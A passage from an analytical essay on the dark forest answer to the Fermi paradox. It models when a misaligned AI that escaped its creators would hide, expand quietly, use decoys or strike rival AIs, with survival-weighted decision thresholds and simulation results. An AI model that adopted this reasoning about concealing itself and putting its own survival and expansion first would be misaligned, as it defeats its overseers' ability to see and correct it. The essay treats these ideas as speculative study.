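2. Nearly all of them lose control to a misaligned AI before they spread visibly themselves.
3. Nearly every such AI hides, stays home, or dies before distant astronomers have much chance to see it.
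4. The AIs that hide keep all their outposts hidden for as long as they last.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* casts doubt on the first condition but doesn't disprove it. The second condition applies to any theory in which AI is the Great Filter. Ivliev cites Michael Garrett's version, in which rapid AI development ends civilizations before they can settle other planets. If the AI dies with its makers, no AI is left that would have to hide, so the visibility objection doesn't arise.

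The third condition is the hardest to meet. If the galaxy has produced 10,000 misaligned AIs, one in ten expands openly, and no hunters exist, astronomers should see about 1,000 expanding AIs. The expected number would fall to one only if just one AI in 10,000 expanded openly, or if hunters destroyed 999 of every 1,000 that did. Even then, the chance of seeing none would be only 37 percent.

Fear alone is unlikely to keep all but one in 10,000 AIs from expanding openly. Every AI might agree about the danger, but those that value resources in proportion to their amount would still expand openly. If one AI in a hundred had such values, that would be 100 of the 10,000. For nearly all of them to hide, they would also have to share goals, or at least a lack of interest in large amounts of resources. The dark forest argument gives no reason to expect that of AIs built by unrelated species.

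Hunters could deal with the exceptions only if there were a great many hunters. Suppose that they never miss but must strike before an AI reaches a second star. To stop an AI spreading from Earth at a tenth of light speed, a hunter would have to live within about 21 light-years. If hunters were scattered at random, about one star in sixteen would need one for 99.9 percent of AIs to have a hunter that close, or some six billion hunters in the galaxy. Self-copying machines could become that numerous. But such a galaxy would resemble Brin's, which killer probes have emptied, and it would be silent even if no AI were afraid.

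The explanation must also work in other galaxies. The infrared survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization captured nearly all the starlight. Suppose each of those galaxies had produced just one AI, and each AI had the same independent chance of building on that scale. That chance would have to be below about 1 in 144,000 for the survey to be more likely than not to find no such galaxy.

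The grabby aliens model suggests a different answer to the visibility objection. Misaligned AIs could be the grabby civilizations, spreading openly in distant galaxies, but so fast that few observers see them before they arrive. This would explain why we have not seen them, but not why there is only about one such civilization per million galaxies. Whatever makes them so rare would have to act before a misaligned AI begins to spread, so the AI would not be the Great Filter.

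## Whether hiding stays the best policy

An AI that starts hiding when it is young may have to keep hiding for millions of years, whether it stays home or expands quietly. Over that time, new evidence, its own growth, or competition could end the policy. Hiding is stable under evidence if the AI keeps believing in dangerous rivals whatever it observes. It is stable under growth if it remains the best policy once the AI holds many systems. It is stable under competition if AIs that hide don't lose nearly everything to AIs that don't.

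### What civilizations learn by watching

In the second simulation in *Dark Forest Theory*, most civilizations that lasted long enough to learn from what they saw went into hiding. New civilizations appear at random times in unclaimed territory. They start small and grow using resources they share with their neighbours, and occasionally one suddenly becomes five times as capable. Larger civilizations are easier to find even when they hide, and a strike is more likely to succeed if the attacker is much more capable than its target. Each civilization counts the others it has found and how many of those a strike destroyed, leaving out any it attacked itself.

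Ou ran the simulation twelve times, for 3,000 steps each. Among civilizations that had lasted at least 100 steps, typically only 10 percent were still broadcasting. Everyone's starting estimate, a 0.5 percent chance that a discovered civilization is destroyed, counts for about as much as 20 observations. Under the standard rule for updating it, a civilization that has found *n* others, and seen strikes destroy *k* of them, puts the danger at

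(*k* + 0.1)/(*n* + 20.1).

If the first civilization it finds is destroyed, its estimate jumps from 0.5 to 5.2 percent. If the first three are destroyed, the estimate reaches 13 percent, which is typical of civilizations in hiding. But after one strike, a civilization would have to find 200 others unharmed before its estimate fell back to 0.5 percent.

An AI in a galaxy like ours has found nobody, so *n* and *k* are both zero and the formula returns the number the AI started with, even after a million years of silence. The silence does affect its estimate of whether rivals exist. But the AI would stay as trusting or fearful as it began, because it has no evidence about what existing rivals do to those they find.

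Civilizations in the simulation also stayed silent when most of the violence was gone. When Ou kept all civilizations equally capable, the peaceful ones never struck first, and 87 percent of newcomers survived their first 100 steps, compared with 13 percent before. About 160 civilizations were alive at a time instead of 20. Yet only 1 percent of the established ones broadcast, because a few hostile neighbours were enough to keep the rest quiet.

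### When fear can stop

An AI could look for rivals, and each search that found none would lower *R*, the probability that a hidden rival exists, though never to zero. Dam notes that anything able to attack takes up space and is never absolutely cold, so others could detect it, but they may not have. An agent that puts survival first would therefore keep hiding as long as being visible added any danger.

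An AI with a finite loss from death can stop hiding at a definite point. Let *D*, *S* and *K* have their meanings from the original argument, so that *K* is again the chance that a strike succeeds. As in Ou's rule, *M* is the loss from death and *B* + *C* is everything the AI gives up by hiding. It should stop hiding when

*R* < (*B* + *C*)/(*D* × *S* × *K* × *M*).

As before, *D* and *K* are one half and *S* is one in ten. If death is 1,000 times as bad as what the AI gives up by hiding, the threshold is 4 percent. Suppose *R* starts at 10 percent and each search has an even chance of finding a rival if one exists. One empty search lowers *R* to 5.3 percent and a second lowers it to 2.7 percent, so the AI can then come out of hiding. If death is a million times as bad, the threshold is 0.004 percent and the AI needs twelve empty searches.

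Those twelve searches have to be independent, and they probably aren't, because a rival that can hide from one kind of telescope may be able to hide from them all. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that any rival that exists can do this. Then *R* never falls below 1.1 percent, however long the AI searches. The AI with the 4 percent threshold still stops hiding after two searches, but the more fearful one hides forever, as it would if its fear of death were infinite.

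A low *R* matters more for expansion than for broadcasting. Kent observes that a message to aliens is wasted if there are none, so anyone thinking of sending one should ask how likely its recipients are to do harm. The probability that recipients exist scales the benefits and dangers of a message equally, so it doesn't affect whether sending one is worthwhile. But stars are just as useful to an AI in an empty galaxy, so a lower chance of anyone else existing reduces the danger of expanding without reducing the benefit. An AI that wants stars might therefore reasonably decide to expand openly and still never send a message.

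### Growing out of the need to hide

In Ou's simulation, the danger a civilization faced depended heavily on how capable it was relative to its neighbours. Even peaceful civilizations struck 68 percent of those they found that were at least five times less capable, and 60 percent of those that were two to five times less capable, because an attack was nearly certain to work and the reply would be feeble. They struck only 1 percent of their rough equals and none that were stronger. A civilization that caught up with its neighbours therefore had little to fear except from hostile ones, which attacked whatever they found.

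Spreading also protects an AI, because each star system it settles reduces the share of its holdings that one strike can destroy. This suggests a policy of hiding first, then spreading quietly, and building openly once it has settled enough systems.

The AI could work out when to stop hiding and build openly. Suppose that building openly adds a 1 percent chance that a rival attacks every system the AI holds, that each attack has an independent 99 percent chance of working, and that losing everything would be 10,000 times as bad as what the AI gives up by hiding. It should then switch once the chance that such an attack destroys all its systems is below 1 percent. With *n* systems that chance is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 1 percent at 459 systems. An expansion front moving at a tenth of light speed would reach that many stars in about 300 years, although the AI would also have to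 wait until its outposts could rebuild one another.

This also depends on whether the outposts would fail independently. If there is a 2 percent chance that an attacker knows of a flaw shared by all the AI's outposts, the chance of losing everything never falls below 2 percent, and the AI never switches from hiding to visible expansion. It would do better to make its outposts different than to found more of them, but outposts that differ are also more likely to turn against one another.

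An AI that hides also gives up more as it grows, from most of one star's light when it has one system to most of the light of 459 stars when it has 459. To a proportional agent, all of that lost light matters. To a satiable agent, almost none of it may matter, and such an agent might spread for safety and then never build anything visible because it has no use for the energy.

Hiding first and building openly later reverses the order proposed by a commenter on *Hidden universal expansion*, in which only the settled interior hides. The commenter was not worried about attacks on the frontier, because settlers coming from behind could try again and overtake the earlier ones. The better order depends on what the AI fears. As it grows, it has more to fear if it minds losing each system, but less if it fears only losing everything. The commenter's order also requires a settled interior, which a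 young AI does not have.

Once the AI has built openly, it can't go back into hiding, because light from its construction is already travelling outward, so it has to rely on its strength. Another commenter suggests that it could threaten to destroy its own resources if attacked, leaving an invader nothing to win. This might deter a rival that wanted territory. But as someone replied in the same discussion, an attacker that only wants to be rid of a future competitor succeeds if it forces that competitor to wreck its own resources. The threat is therefore least effective against the rivals in the dark forest argument, who attack out of fear, unless the AI could also do them serious damage.

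### Waiting to learn more

Kent suggests that a thoughtful species might watch for a long time before it advertises itself. Waiting is attractive because an AI can reveal itself later but can't undo being seen. But waiting is safer only if the AI learns something in the meantime and its rivals don't become more dangerous faster than it learns.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that hunters are nearby, and if they are, expanding openly has a 50 percent chance of being fatal. Expanding now therefore carries a 5 percent risk of death. If the AI watches from home for 1,000 years first, it has a 60 percent chance of detecting any hunters that are there, in which case it stays hidden and safe. If it detects none, it expands. This plan lowers the risk of death from expanding to 2 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if the AI has less than about a 3 percent chance of being destroyed at home during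 those 1,000 years.

Now suppose that the hunters improve while the AI watches, so that a later expansion is certain to be fatal if they are there. The risk from expanding after the wait is then 4 percent, and waiting is worthwhile only if the risk at home during the wait is below about 1 percent. Waiting never helps if the AI learns nothing by watching, and even with a 40 percent chance of discovering the hunters, the risk after waiting is 6 percent, so the AI should have expanded at once.

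Rivals might well grow faster than the AI learns. In Ou's simulation, sudden leaps in ability doubled the share of discoveries that ended in a first strike by a peaceful civilization, from 18 to 36 percent. An AI would be even worse off if it slept through the wait to save energy, or travelled so fast that little time passed on board. Reiss and Feng think that a civilization in this position might hide and also send out probes to neutralise possible enemies in advance, in which case a patient AI could become one of the threats that others fear.

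The AI could learn faster by using a decoy, as Luo Ji does in Liu's novel. It could build something conspicuous at a star it did not need, far from home and with nothing to connect the two. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that hunters live within 100 light-years of the decoy, and a 90 percent chance that they would attack it if they did. If the decoy were still intact after a little over 200 years, the chance that those hunters exist would fall to about 1 percent. The AI could not get this evidence through silence alone. But a clever hunter might recognise the bait, and the AI would first have to reach the other star unnoticed. Staying home is therefore a poor way to wait if the AI can expand quietly, because it can watch and spread at the same time.

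### Selection for silence and selection for speed

Even if hiding is the best choice for each AI that considers it, AIs that never considered it might fill the galaxy. Selection could favour either kind.

Kent argues that hiding could work better between planets than it does on Earth, where many species use camouflage but plenty of successful ones live in full view of their competitors. Habitable planets are so far apart that a predator may never find an inhabited one unless something draws attention to it. Staying unnoticed could then be by far the best way to avoid losing a fight. Some species might survive only because they lacked the initiative to leave home, or because their planets looked useless to everyone else. Kent admits it isn't evident that selection would turn out this way.

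The argument for speed comes from Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, an economic model of colonies that send out "seeds" to found further colonies. Whoever lands first at a star keeps it. If *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the trip, it has on average

*N*/*A*

surviving daughters. A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, but its descendants fall behind. Suppose that a colony's resources double every five years and one seed in ten survives. After 50 years the colony can launch 1,000 seeds and have 100 daughters. If it had left after 17 years, it could have launched only 10 seeds and had one daughter, but one is enough to keep the line going. With stars ten light-years apart and seeds that travel at half the speed of light, the patient line advances at 0.14 times light speed and the hasty one at 0.27. The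 hasty line gets to every new star first. In Hanson's model this continues until colonies at the frontier have only one surviving daughter each and move as fast as they can sustain.

Selection for speed at such a frontier removes anything that slows a colony down, including caution. If the hasty line spent ten more years at each stop hiding its work, it would slow to 0.21 times the speed of light, and lines that didn't hide would overtake it. Hanson sees no obvious reason in the model for colonists to hide. But they might not build much that is visible, such as Dyson swarms, either. They are too hurried for slow projects, and few stay far behind the frontier, so the model predicts large quiet regions full of unused resources.

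Hanson's result requires colonies whose values differ or can change, and that are free to act on those values. If an AI copied its goals accurately into every outpost, the colonies' values would not vary in this way. The result also requires many generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that if probes travel very long distances in one hop, there are few generations for selection to act on. So selection for speed may be weak within a single AI's territory. It could still operate between unrelated AIs, since whichever spread faster would end up with more territory.

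### When one AI breaks the silence

Smith doubts that the dark forest is a robust equilibrium, and the simplest test is to let everyone hide except one. Suppose that AIs spread quietly at a tenth of light speed and a single AI spreads openly at half of light speed. Nobody fights, and each star goes to whoever arrives first. If two AIs start at the same time, a distance *d* apart, and the open one is *k* times as fast, the quiet one gets only a sphere with a radius of

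*dk*/(*k*<sup>2</sup> − 1).

If *k* is 5 and the distance is 1,000 light-years, the radius is 208 light-years, and a region that size contains roughly 100,000 of the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars. Even if the open AI were only 10 percent faster, the quiet one would be confined to a radius of about 5,200 light-years, which covers around one percent of the area of the galaxy's disc.

An AI that expanded openly would not necessarily spread much faster than one that hid. A hidden AI using only a ten-thousandth of the Sun's light would collect enough energy to launch a one-tonne probe at half of light speed in less than a millisecond. But that probe has to shed about 30 times as much energy when it brakes as one moving at a tenth of light speed, so it is easier to notice on arrival. To stay hidden, the AI would probably have to use slower or much smaller probes.

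The example also gives both AIs the same starting date. Crossing the galaxy at a tenth of light speed takes about a million years. By Crawford's estimate, if civilizations are common, they have an average head start of 2.5 billion years on humanity. Within one galaxy, the oldest expander would therefore usually beat the fastest, and the oldest could have been a quiet one. Speed matters more between galaxies, where the distances are larger. Hanson and colleagues expect each grabby civilization eventually to control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even if there were 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one, and each quiet one held a whole galaxy, the grabby one would hold at least ten times as much as all of them combined.

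An AI that wanted only one star might not mind being outnumbered like this if the expander left it alone. But it could not count on that, so even contented hiders would have a reason to stop an open expander early.

The risk of destruction needed to deter an expander depends on its values. Spreading five times as fast in every direction gives a proportional agent 125 times as much territory in the same time, so it would take the gamble unless hunters destroy more than 99.2 percent of those who try. If expanding openly made it only 10 percent faster, it would gain a third more territory, and a 25 percent chance of destruction would deter it. A much smaller risk would deter a satiable agent that already had all it needed.

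### Who would punish an open expander

A civilization that attacks may reveal itself, so it has a reason to leave the attack to others. Ou cites an argument that striking whatever one finds stops being an equilibrium if unseen civilizations would notice a strike more easily than they would find a hidden civilization. In Ou's simulation, when each strike had a 60 percent chance of exposing the attacker, peaceful civilizations struck 14 percent of those they found instead of 36 percent. When the penalty for striking was 5 percent of the penalty for extinction, the share fell to 1 percent.

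Having more hunters can make a strike less likely. Suppose that several hunters see the same expander, one strike is certain to destroy it, and striking costs a hunter a fifth of what it gains from the expander's death. Each would prefer that another hunter strike, and they are too far apart to see in time whether one has. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In equilibrium, the hunters strike with a probability that leaves each indifferent between striking and waiting. The chance that nobody strikes is then 4 percent with two hunters and 17 percent with ten.

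Some hunters would still have their own reasons to attack. Kent argues that even a species that prefers to stay hidden may attack a conspicuous neighbour, because "noisy neighbours" draw predators to the area. Moving away would be dangerous too, since the search for a new home might attract attention. Destroying the neighbour early may keep predators from coming if they have not yet noticed it, and may add little to the danger if they have. An open expander is also getting closer, so the nearest hunter has the most to lose by waiting for others to act.

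Punishment can keep newcomers quiet only if they see that the victim died and can guess why. In Ou's simulation, civilizations learned to hide because they saw others destroyed. But a hunter that wants to stay hidden has a reason to conceal its attacks. It could try to avoid suspicion by making its victim appear to have destroyed itself, though Kent notes that this would stop being believable if several neighbours seemed to do so within a short time. A commenter on *Hidden universal expansion* suggests that an attacker might keep a captured civilization's signals going as camouflage, which would protect the hunter but deter nobody.

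The threat stays credible, then, if everyone can see a strike but nobody can trace it, and if the hunter stands to lose more by letting the expander live than by having the strike noticed. A hunter could meet the first condition by firing from an expendable outpost that contains nothing pointing to its home. Machines programmed to attack regardless of the consequences for themselves would not need to meet the second, but they are close to Brin's killer probes, and their makers would have to trust them for a very long time.

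The threat is also much more credible against a young AI than an established one. In the simulation, peaceful civilizations attacked weaker ones but not their equals, and interstellar hunters would have trouble catching an expansion already under way. An AI that hid until it was strong could therefore start expanding visibly after the danger of punishment had mostly passed. To prevent that, hunters would have to find it while it was still hiding.

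A single dominant hunter could not leave the job of punishing open expanders to anyone else. Kent considers a galaxy ruled by one predator species that stays as stealthy as possible, perhaps alongside others that have escaped its notice, and thinks that advertising oneself there would most likely be suicidal. Such a hunter could punish every open expander because it would fear exposure less than anyone else. But to have weapons close enough to each new AI, it would have had to spread across the galaxy itself. Silence would then last because the first expander spread quietly, not because every AI separately decided to hide.
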